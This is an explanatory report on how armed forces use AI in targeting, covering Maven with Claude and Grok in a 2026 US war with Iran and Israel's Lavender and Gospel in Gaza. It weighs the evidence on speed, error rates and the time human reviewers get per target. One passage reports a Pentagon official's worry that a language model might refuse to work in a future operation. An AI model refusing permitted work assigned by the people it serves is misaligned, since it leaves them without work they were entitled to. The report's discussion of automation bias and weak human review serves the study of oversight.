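# Military uses of AI in recent conflicts and the debate over which countries should lead frontier AI

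## How armed forces use AI, and what it means to lead in frontier AI

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search intelligence, find and rank targets, guide weapons, and plan supplies and repairs. The United States has used it in its 2026 war with Iran, Israel in Gaza, and both sides in the war in Ukraine, as the London policy institute Chatham House recounts in *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Some of these systems run on general-purpose models that companies also sell to programmers and office workers. Their military use has therefore become part of the debate over which countries should lead in developing the most capable AI.

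### The targeting cycle

Militaries call the steps that lead to a strike the targeting cycle or, informally, the kill chain. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, issued in 2021, divides the cycle into deliberate and dynamic targeting. Deliberate targeting covers targets known early enough to include in a written plan, which usually takes three or four days to prepare. Dynamic targeting, which sometimes takes only minutes, covers targets identified too late for the plan. Both follow essentially the same steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. In a student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, deliberate targeting begins earlier, with the commander's objectives, because each target should serve a stated purpose. The U.S. Army uses a shorter model (decide, detect, deliver, assess), and its doctrine does not yet establish where AI belongs in it,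 according to the Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed*.

To find a target, analysts search video, radar returns or intercepted calls for something that might be worth attacking. The difficulty is the volume of data. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by an executive of the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. Software can go through the images first and mark vehicles or people for an analyst to look at. It can also start from data about individuals, comparing their phone records, contacts and changes of address with those of suspected fighters, as Israel's Lavender system reportedly did.

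Next, the Air Force's "fix" step confirms what the object is and exactly where it is, and the "track" step keeps it in view. If the sensors lose it, the staff may have to start again. AI helps by combining readings from different sensors and following a moving object from frame to frame. Tracking a person may consist of getting an alert when a particular phone reaches a particular place.

Then someone has to validate the target, which in Air Force doctrine means checking that it still serves the commander's aims, that its location is right, and that a strike would comply with the law and with the rules of engagement (the orders that say when troops may use force). AI might help protect civilians at this stage. A supplier's representative quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* described software that detects civilians passing near a target,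 whom staff might otherwise miss, and lets the user confirm or reject each detection. That would be valuable if it works, but a camera cannot detect a family indoors, and people may trust a screen with no civilians marked on it more than they should.

Approving a strike involves choosing a weapon as well as authorizing its use. For planned missions, the US joint force commander approves the plan, and authority to fire then passes to the crews. A strike by an armed drone that spots its own target may need much less coordination to approve. Decision software can rank the available aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike. In public demonstrations of the Maven Smart System, the main US targeting platform, the user can order the strike from the same screen.

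During the strike, AI can take over the steering. Terminal guidance software keeps a drone or missile on its target over the last stretch of flight, which is useful when jamming cuts the radio link to the pilot. Afterwards, image analysis can help assess the damage and whether the target needs a second strike.

Speed is the benefit armed forces most often claim from AI. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* says the old manual process took 15 to 20 minutes or more from an observer's sighting to the first shot, and that AI mainly helps by shortening every step without replacing any. A shorter total time does not show whether the time was saved by searching faster, which need not endanger civilians, or by checking less, which could endanger them a great deal. In 2021, Air Force doctrine warned, without referring to AI, that staff absorbed in the daily rhythm of strikes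 can slide into "blind target servicing".

### Four kinds of system

"Military AI" is a loose label. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that a criticism of one system often fails to apply to another, and they compare two products. Clearview AI's software recognises faces, so ethnic bias and false matches are obvious risks. Primer's software transcribes and summarises intercepted Russian speech, so it can't mismatch faces, but it might misinterpret a harmless local expression. Four kinds of system matter most for this report.

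Computer vision detects and labels objects in images and video. Developers train it on large numbers of example pictures, and it tends to fail when the scene in front of it differs from those pictures. Wood and colleagues take the case of a South Korean anti-tank missile, the Cheongeom, whose advertised training set of more than 800,000 frames sounds enormous. Played as film, they calculate, it would last between about four and nine hours. (Well-chosen still images can teach a model more than continuous footage would, so the comparison is a little unfair, but it does put the number in proportion.)

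Decision-support systems gather data and present it to people who make the formal decision. They may describe a situation, predict what comes next or recommend an action. Armed forces have used them since the 1970s, at first with hand-written rules, though newer systems learn patterns from data. Much of their work doesn't involve targets. For example, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has studied their use for resupplying artillery with ammunition. CSET also reports that a US Army corps using Maven did with 20 people what had taken a team of 2,000 in 2003. This comparison best explains the enthusiasm for these systems, but it came from a demonstration and measured staff and output, not how many of the targets were right.

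The US Defense Department, quoted in Sari (2026), defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further input from an operator. Such a weapon need not contain AI, and some writers include landmines. People still make choices, but earlier and in general terms, by setting what type of object the weapon may attack and where. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) identify two important differences between these weapons and decision support systems. An autonomous weapon operates only while the mission is being carried out, whereas decision support can be used at several stages of the targeting cycle. The weapon also executes a targeting decision, whereas decision support helps a person make one.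 An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian car for a military one can therefore fire at once, but if a decision support system makes the same mistake, a person has to act on it before anyone is killed.

The line is not always clear. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire, and an automatic mode, in which the system decides. Whether it meets the definition therefore depends on a setting, and Blanchard and Bruun conclude that policy should address how forces configure and command a system as well as what the system is. Drones with terminal guidance are similarly hard to classify. The pilot may pick the target and the software only track it, or the software may choose among several vehicles after the drone loses its link to the pilot.

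Large language models are the newest of the four in military use. Developers train them on web text, books and code, which makes them usable for many tasks. An analyst can ask one a question in plain English, or have it summarise large numbers of reports or suggest possible courses of action. One US start-up has advertised a chatbot as an aid to choosing the munition for a given target. These models predict likely sequences of words and, as Chatham House notes, they will probably be right most of the time and will sometimes be wrong. Their errors can also be harder to catch than those of computer vision. An analyst can see from an image that a vehicle labelled as a truck is a bus, but a false sentence in a summary reads just like a true one. To find it, the analyst has to go back to the documents that the summary was meant to save them from reading.

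Large platforms combine several kinds of AI. Maven shows computer-vision detections on a map, recommends weapons and includes a language model. A report that "AI chose the target" therefore doesn't specify which component did what, or what a person did afterwards.

### The law, and the people who have to apply it

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places three duties on those who plan and carry out attacks. Distinction requires them to attack only fighters and military objects, never civilians who are taking no part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm, including in their choice of weapon.

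Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) traces these duties to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, especially Article 57. The United States and Israel have not ratified the Protocol, but customary law, which binds states whether or not they join a treaty, contains the same core duties. These duties apply to human decision-makers, whatever software they use. Proportionality depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a high civilian death toll does not by itself prove a breach, nor does a toll of zero prove that a strike was lawful.

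AI causes the most argument over the word "feasible." A treaty on conventional weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military considerations. A commander under fire can do less checking than one with a day to spare. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions, argues that a force cannot adopt a faster system and then use the resulting time pressure as an excuse. The treaty's definition does not address time pressure that an army creates for itself. Still, the argument is strong when waiting would have put the attacker at little disadvantage, and weaker when the target was about to fire or disappear.

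Most armed forces answer such worries by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. How well this safeguard works depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe two forms. In an error of omission, people fail to act because the system did not alert them. In an error of commission, they follow a wrong instruction, in severe cases despite contrary evidence in front of them. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites the 2003 Iraq war, when US Patriot batteries fired on friendly aircraft, including a British one.

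Operators can also trust automation too little. Kahn and colleagues include a case involving the US Navy's Aegis combat system in which people's bias against the automation caused the harm, so more distrust of machines is not a general remedy. Operators need a fair idea of when the system is likely to be wrong, and the time and information to act on it. Experiments have tested how often they manage this.

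### Frontier AI, and what "leading" means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. The models that qualify keep changing, since a frontier model becomes an ordinary one within a year or two. The term excludes much of the software described above. Programs that recognise tanks or steer a drone through its last few hundred metres are narrow tools that a country could build without being anywhere near the frontier.

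People who say that a country leads in frontier AI may mean several things. Often they mean that its companies have the best models, as judged by tests of reasoning, coding or science. Such a lead can be a matter of months, and it belongs mainly to the companies, which may not do what their government wants. Others mean compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run models. This changes more slowly, and governments can act on it directly, for instance through export controls on advanced chips.

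A country may also lead because its AI is the most widely used. Foreign firms, ministries and armies that build their work around its models come to depend on it for updates and access. In a military example, NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025. Finally, leading can mean setting the rules that others follow, through law, technical standards or control of access to a market. The European Union adopted a broad AI law in 2024 although the strongest models came from elsewhere.

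A country can have one of these kinds of lead without the others, and an argument for one may do little to support another. Arguing that a country should stay ahead in model quality, for example, does not justify letting it write everyone's rules. None of these leads automatically produces military strength, either. CSIS points out that Maven runs on classified networks, which severely limits the choice of language models. In CSET's studies of ammunition supply and air planning, the main obstacle was getting the data, much of which sat in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. An army with a second-best model and orderly records might well get more out of AI than one with the best model but without the networks or data to use it.

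Military AI is part of the debate over which countries should lead frontier AI because the companies building frontier models also supply them to armed forces. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified US networks, and SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply theirs. Arguments that a particular country should lead also depend on a claim about how it would use that power, and its conduct in war is one of the few sources of evidence.

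### Kinds of evidence

Official statements show what a government is willing to say in public, but they tend to be vague on important details. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US campaign against Iran, confirmed the use of "a variety of advanced AI tools" but named none. Performance figures usually come from an interested party. Ukraine's defence ministry, for example, says that AI can save analysts up to 90 per cent of the time they spend spotting signs of the enemy in images, but does not explain how it reached that figure. Suppliers have products to sell, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat the marketing of Palantir, the company behind Maven, without scrutiny.

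Soldiers' testimony can reveal what officials leave out. Public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence staff. When such sources are unnamed, readers cannot judge their motives or how much of the system they saw, and several people from one unit may be describing the same small part of a war. Combat data can be selective because the side that collects it also decides what to release. Weapons recovered from the battlefield are harder to misrepresent. Investigators can identify their chips and cameras, but can seldom tell whether the software worked or how often anyone switched it on.

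Investigators of a single strike can often work out what hit a building, but they have more difficulty finding out why it was on the target list because the records that explain this tend to be classified. Casualty counts measure harm but don't identify its cause, since the same number of deaths could result from faulty software, old intelligence or a commander who accepted the risk. Experiments isolate causes better because researchers can give machine advice to some participants and not others, but no lives depend on the participants' answers, and the participants may not be soldiers.

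Court records contain what named officials and companies told a judge, but each side files what helps its case. Rules and votes at the United Nations show what states are prepared to promise. Surveys show whom people say they trust, though the answers can shift with the question's wording or that week's news.

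## What the United States has said about AI in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026, in a campaign that the US military calls Operation Epic Fury. American officials have readily said that AI helped them run the campaign, but they have said much less about how. Some of the detail comes from officers and officials speaking on the record, and some comes from a lawsuit over gas turbines in Mississippi. Nearly every account of what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did in the war comes from unnamed sources.

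### From drone footage to targeting

Project Maven began in 2017, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Bob Work set up a Pentagon team to bring AI into military operations and put a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, in charge. Its first task was to use computer vision to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against working on military AI. Palantir, which makes software for combining data from many sources, stepped in soon afterwards.

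In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) counted at least 21 software and AI companies that worked on Maven, including Palantir, with some competing to supply the same part. Palantir came to share the lead contract as it became the main supplier of the user interface and the software that routes requests between desks. Several other firms supplied computer-vision algorithms, so the name "Palantir's Maven" is slightly misleading.

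The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps turned Maven from an intelligence project into a targeting system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In the first, in late 2020, an algorithm found an inflatable tank in satellite images of a North Carolina base, and a Marine missile unit hit it. Passing the target along digitally took 743 minutes. By 2024 it took less than one, according to a general quoted in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Comparing later results with a first attempt makes the improvement look larger, and an inflatable tank in the open is an easy target. Probasco found that even after soldiers came to value the software, they switched algorithms off when they noticed the accuracy slipping. That is a healthy habit, but probably easier to keep up in an exercise, with the developers in the room, than in a war.

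Commanders used early versions of Maven during the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan and to support Israel after October 2023. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines its early use in Somalia. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000, according to the Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). On 9 March, in the second week of the war, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it a regular place in the defence budget. The Pentagon's request for 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system.

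### How the Maven Smart System works

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave the fullest official description of AI's use in the war, speaking on the record at a Palantir conference on 12 March. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) summarised his account. Public demonstrations and company documents provide some of the missing details.

Maven first combines data that used to be in separate systems, such as radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and reports. Central Command, the US headquarters responsible for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024, and people in the industry have told CSIS that the number has risen a good deal since. Before Maven, analysts sometimes worked from printouts collected from terminals in different places. Cukor roughly estimates that staff spent 97 per cent of their time getting data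 and 3 per cent analysing it.

Computer-vision models then search the images and live video. When a model detects a possible target, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen, and a person can check the label.

A strike requires many steps beyond marking an object on a screen. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the planning process, which begins when a commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets to the available munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes. Planners turn the results into a war plan, which operations staff use to write orders for particular units. Maven shortens some of these stages.

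Maven probably saves the most manual work in matching targets with units to strike them. The software identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and proposes a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munition. Stanley said this work once took eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. After a strike, Maven can take in damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

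Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform connects the language model to Maven, so an officer can type a question or ask for a list instead of searching each source. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and work out possible courses of action. They can also search thousands of computer-vision detections for patterns over time. Other uses are clerical, such as searching the rules on what intelligence the United States may share with an ally.

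Accounts differ on whether the language model recommends targets. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* says Claude recommends what to hit and with what weapon. Defense One describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that coordinates other modules, many of which predate language models. The two descriptions may differ less than they seem to. Suppose an officer asks for the fifty most important missile sites, and the model passes the request to other software and arranges the answers. The model has not found any of the sites, but it may well have influenced which ones the officer reads about first, which matters when there are thousands of candidates and a limited number of aircraft.

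People are involved in at least two steps. Someone checks the computer's label, and later a request to strike goes up the chain of command for approval. Defense Department policy still requires that humans select all targets. These checks serve different purposes, since confirming that a labeled object is a missile launcher does not establish who else is nearby. Both also depend on the underlying data, which was apparently years out of date in the case of the girls' school that the United States hit in Minab.

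### The number of targets

Central Command (CENTCOM) published running totals of targets struck during the first weeks of the war. Defense One (2026) reported the first-day figure from a CENTCOM fact sheet. WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* gives the two-day figure, and Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM Reports Strikes on Over 5,000 Iranian Targets in First Ten Days* gives the ten-day figure. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, gave the total for the first hundred hours in remarks carried by Israel National News. The later totals come from successive editions of CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). All the totals are on the record and count only American strikes. The daily averages in the last column are rough because most of the totals are rounded minimums.

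| Time since the start | Targets struck | Source | Average per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | more than 1,000 | Defense One | 1,000 |
| 48 hours | more than 1,250 | WDEF | 250 |
| just under 100 hours | nearly 2,000 | Israel National News | 350 |
| 10 days | more than 5,000 | Kurdistan24 | 500 |
| 13 days | about 6,000 | CENTCOM | 330 |
| 29 days | more than 11,000 | CENTCOM | 310 |
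| 38 days | more than 13,000 | CENTCOM | 220 |

The first-day total of about a thousand targets can't show how much Maven contributed, although reports usually cite it as the measure of what AI can do and CSIS calls it ten times what was possible before Maven. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters on 2 March that the campaign followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against this set of targets, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. So staff had prepared many of the first thousand targets long before the war, which fits the drop to about 250 on the second day. The United States had also sent two aircraft carriers and 200 fighter aircraft to the region, and the number of aircraft limits how many bombs can be dropped, whatever software is used. Maven may still have helped a great deal with the planning and scheduling.

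Later targets are a better test, because a mobile launcher that moved the night before can't have been in a years-old plan. The published totals do not separate such targets from planned ones.

They also don't show whether the strikes achieved their purpose. O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Iran was still hitting US forces in the region in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken speed and scale for victory.

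### A thousand decisions an hour

Critics of military AI often mention a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds, which sounds like very little time to decide whether to kill someone.

The figure of 1,000 an hour comes from Probasco's study of the 18th Airborne Corps. She wrote that Army leaders hoped firing units would make a thousand "high-quality decisions" in an hour, by which she meant "choosing and dismissing targets", so the figure included decisions not to fire. It was an aspiration in 2024 and did not describe the war with Iran. Later writers have stated it more strongly. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* describes a present ability to nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour for strikes.

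The 3.6 seconds is the gap between one finished decision and the next, not the time anyone spends on a target, because people can work in parallel. If reviewers each take separate targets, the average time available for a target is 3.6 seconds multiplied by the number of reviewers. Twenty reviewers would have 72 seconds per target, and a hundred would have six minutes. Giving every target ten minutes would require about 167 people reviewing at once. The rates in the war itself don't measure time spent on each target either. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in 38 days is roughly one every four minutes, but some of those targets had been under study since long before.

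This arithmetic is only partly reassuring. If every target has to pass one particular lawyer or commander, that person cannot share the work and, at a thousand targets an hour, would have 3.6 seconds for each. A large staff of analysts sending targets to a few approvers would make the problem worse. Judging how well targets were checked therefore requires knowing how many people did each job and how many targets each person handled.

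### What officials have confirmed, and what sources say about Claude

In a video on 11 March, when the count stood at more than 5,500 targets, Cooper confirmed that his forces were using AI, DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reported. He said advanced tools could turn work that had taken hours or even days into seconds, but humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. At a Pentagon briefing on 16 April, he added that he had met teams who used AI every day to sift information, according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. Sifting information could cover anything from supply reports to lists of people to kill.

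The best-known account of Claude's role is in The Washington Post's *Pentagon leverages AI in Iran strikes amid feud with Anthropic*, which relies on unnamed sources. Three people familiar with Maven told the newspaper that the system was providing targeting in real time. Two of them said that Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets during planning, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. One said the tools also evaluated strikes afterwards.

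Claude was part of Maven. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and its chief executive, Alex Karp, told reporters in March that its products were integrated with Anthropic. Four days before the war, Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that Claude was still the only model in use on classified systems. If commanders used Maven's language features in the first days, they were almost certainly using Claude. It is much less certain what Claude did. "Maven, powered by Claude, suggested hundreds of targets" would be a fair description whether Claude picked out the targets itself or compiled a list of targets that older software had picked out. Hundreds of targets is also a small share of the 13,000.

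### Grok and the gas turbines

The most specific official evidence about a language model concerns Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. It emerged from a lawsuit in which the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, accuses xAI of running gas turbines without permits in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its data centres. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, and on 15 June it filed a sworn statement by Stanley in support.

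Stanley stated that the military had deployed Grok in Maven for missions that included targeting, intelligence, readiness and recruitment. Grok was one of four AI models supporting operations on secret and top-secret networks, according to The Decoder's *DOJ invokes national security to defend xAI's unpermitted gas turbines*. Stanley stated that Maven users process nearly two billion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) a day on the top-secret network, the equivalent of about 1.5 billion words. Divided among 100,000 users, that would be 15,000 words each, or a few long documents. The true figure per person is probably higher, because many users will not have top-secret access.

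Citing Stanley's most quoted figure, Air Force Times reported that US forces had used Grok to help deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in four days. But in the passage of his statement quoted in Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, Stanley credited Maven as a whole. He then encouraged the other reading by calling the result a testament to the efficiency that Grok made possible. His numbers closely match those Cooper gave for all American strikes in just under a hundred hours, so the statement credits Maven with the entire opening of the campaign and leaves open how much Grok contributed.

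The dates also raise doubts. Claude had been the only model on classified systems until days before, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has said that integrating others took a lot of work. It seems more likely that Grok joined Maven later and that Stanley used Maven's early record to illustrate the system's value, though engineers may have connected Grok within days.

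xAI went further in October, telling a federal appeals court that US forces depend on Grok for targeting in an ongoing conflict, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). The company did not name the conflict and cited declarations already filed in the lower court, so its brief adds little independent support for the government's account. Both xAI and the government wanted to keep the turbines running, which gave them a reason to make Grok sound indispensable. Still, lying under oath is a crime, and Stanley is in a position to know which models Maven contains. His statement is good evidence that the military uses Grok for targeting work, but weak evidence that Grok made much difference.

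### The raid in Venezuela

Reports of Claude's use in combat began before the war. On 3 January 2026, US special operations forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Scientific American, the Wall Street Journal then reported that the forces had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Two sources told Axios (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026) that the military used Claude during the operation as well as in preparing for it. Axios could not confirm what Claude did, or whether the Palantir partnership was involved. The Washington Post's sources also mentioned the raid, though the three outlets may have spoken to some of the same people.

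Nobody has confirmed the reports outright. Anthropic did not deny them, saying only that it could not comment on whether any particular operation had involved Claude. Michael came closest to confirming them officially, in a podcast interview described in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026). He said that Anthropic asked Palantir after the raid whether the operation had used its AI, and that he began to worry the software might refuse to work in "the next fight like this one". His worry makes most sense if Claude had played some part in the raid. Anthropic has called the inquiry routine. It told Axios that it had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners beyond routine technical matters. The disagreement contributed to the contract dispute that later went to court.

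The military probably used Claude in the raid, but none of the reports shows that Claude chose anyone for attack. The military had previously used the model to analyse satellite images and intelligence, and a raid to seize one man needs a lot of such analysis.

### What remains undisclosed

No official has identified the strikes in which AI played a part. Chatham House said in March that it was unclear how and to what extent US forces were using Maven and other AI tools in Iran. In July CSET, whose researchers had watched Maven being built, was still citing media reports for its importance to the campaign. Stanley's sworn statement doesn't show what AI did in any particular strike, because a system that contributes to every strike could have proposed the target in one case and only displayed it on a map in another. This uncertainty lets the Pentagon credit AI with a success without showing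 what the AI did, and lets critics blame AI for a disaster on equally little evidence, as GZERO Media notes some did after Minab.

The Pentagon has not released error rates from the war either. The White House maintained in April that all targets were legitimate military ones, while The New York Times and other outlets documented damage to civilian facilities. A useful error rate would have to separate wrong detections from correct ones that drew on an old database, and include mistakes that people caught before anyone fired. Accuracy scores from peacetime tests are a poor substitute because the weather, the sensors and the enemy's efforts to hide all change.

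The US statements also omit how long reviews take and how many people do them. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Knowing how often reviewers reject Maven's proposals would help to test that. If they reject almost nothing, either the proposals are very good or the reviewers are not really checking. A second team could find out which by examining a random sample of approved targets without seeing the first team's verdicts. Central Command could do this in secret and publish only the percentages.

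## What Israeli soldiers and officials have said about AI targeting in Gaza

Most of the detail about Israel's use of AI comes from intelligence staff who spoke to reporters anonymously, and the military disputes much of what they said. The staff described the bombing of Gaza that followed 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel and abducted about 240.

Most later accounts rely on two investigations by +972 Magazine, a left-leaning outlet, and its Hebrew-language sister site, Local Call. *A mass assassination factory*, published in November 2023, drew on accounts from seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), published the following April, drew on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets.

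### The Gospel, Lavender and "Where's Daddy?"

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures to bomb, including tunnels, the homes of suspected militants and what the army calls "power targets", such as high-rises and government offices. The military announced in November 2023 that it was using the Gospel to produce targets "at a fast pace". It also said the system reduced civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

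Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, has said the army at times found only 50 targets a year in Gaza, while its AI-based targeting centre produced 100 a day during the May 2021 war. He was comparing quiet years with a war, so the figures exaggerate the gain. A better comparison is with earlier bombing campaigns. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that at 100 to 200 strikes a day, the air force ran out of militarily valuable targets after ten days in 2021 and three weeks in 2014. In 2023 it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day, and the strikes continued after that.

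Lavender scores almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. Engineers give the software data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and it bases the scores on features these members share. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggested features for a system of this kind, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months. Officers set the score above which someone becomes a potential target.

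Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) identifies the likely method as "positive unlabeled learning", in which the training data contain some known militants and many people whose status is unconfirmed. Because the data include no confirmed civilians, a high score for someone of unknown status could mean that the software has found a hidden militant or made a mistake. Human Rights Watch says the process relies largely on guesswork. That seems too strong, since the method can work if people check a sample of the results, but its accuracy then depends heavily on how well they check.

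"Where's Daddy?" tracks the phones of people already on a list and alerts an officer when one of them arrives home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that Israel uses a tool with this function but did not confirm any other technical details. One of Abraham's sources said he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

### What the officers described

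In earlier wars, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and officers built a case against each one by hand. After 7 October, it made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. Israel had not routinely tracked the junior members, so the army turned to Lavender, which at its peak marked up to 37,000 people.

About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked several hundred of Lavender's selections and judged that 90 per cent had been correctly linked to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, long enough to tell from a voice whether it was a man. A woman's voice meant a mistake, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings, but this check could not detect civilian men whom Lavender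 had wrongly selected.

The sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 expected civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, though it had previously allowed none for targets of that rank. B. remembered the limit falling to five after the first week and then rising again. The army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths for some senior commanders. Three sources said it used only unguided bombs on the junior targets, to save the expensive ones.

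This testimony is unusually good in some respects, because the officers described their own work, including things that reflect badly on them, and weren't uniformly hostile to the software. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The sources also agreed with the military that Hamas operates from among civilians.

But six people are a small sample of a large army, and some details rest on fewer. Four gave the number 37,000, while the 20-second figure describes B.'s own routine. The dates also don't quite match. The army reportedly approved the lists about two weeks into the war, yet another officer, E., told Abraham that the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. A third source said the army expanded its targeting to everyone on the list a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. The sources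 may have seen different parts of the campaign.

Repetition has made the evidence look broader than it is. The Guardian's report on Lavender is not separate confirmation of +972's, because it used the same sources, as The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* points out. An article from the Lieber Institute at West Point, citing +972, also changed Abraham's "as many as 37,000" to "at least 37,000".

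### Ten per cent of 37,000

If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, Lavender wrongly listed 3,700 people. That figure depends on what the officers who checked the sample counted as an error.

They must have meant that 10 per cent of the list was wrong, not 10 per cent of everyone Lavender scored. Ten per cent of Gaza's 2.3 million people would be 230,000 errors, but the software could have wrongly listed at most 37,000 people and missed at most about 30,000, Israel's estimate of Hamas's membership. Accuracy across the whole population would also be a useless measure, because software that listed nobody would have been right about nearly 99 per cent of Gazans.

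Hamas also governed Gaza, so "affiliated with Hamas" could include police and civil defence workers, who are normally civilians in law. One source said that the training data included civil defence workers. If the people checking the sample counted police and civil defence workers as correct, more than 10 per cent of the people on the list were not lawful targets.

B. also said that the army lowered the cut-off score on days when it didn't have enough targets, so the list grew and shrank. Names added at a lower score are presumably wrong more often, so an error rate measured on one list may not apply to the list at its longest. The table shows how much these choices matter. The assumptions in its last three rows are illustrations, not reported figures.

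| What counts as an error | Assumption | People wrongly listed |
|---|---|---|
| No affiliation with Hamas | 10% of the list, as reported | 3,700 |
| The same, allowing for chance in the sample | The sample had 300 names | 2,400 to 5,000 |
| Also police and civil defence workers | They make up another 10% of the list | 7,400 |
| No affiliation, after the army lowers the threshold | 20,000 names with 10% wrong, then 17,000 more with 30% wrong | 7,100 |

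Nobody has published how many people on the list Israel attacked, so none of these figures is a death count. Some mistakes also happened after a person was listed. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, whom the army then bombed at home. Checking only whether the named person belonged to Hamas would have missed these cases.

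### The Israeli military's reply

The military's full reply appears in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The military called some of the claims baseless and said others reflected a misunderstanding of its directives and international law. It said that Hamas uses civilians as human shields and fights from homes, hospitals, mosques and schools. It also said that Israel strikes only military targets, follows the rules of proportionality and precaution, and investigates exceptional incidents.

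The military said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on militants, not a list of people approved for attack. It said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. It also said that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets and that its policy on this had not changed during the war.

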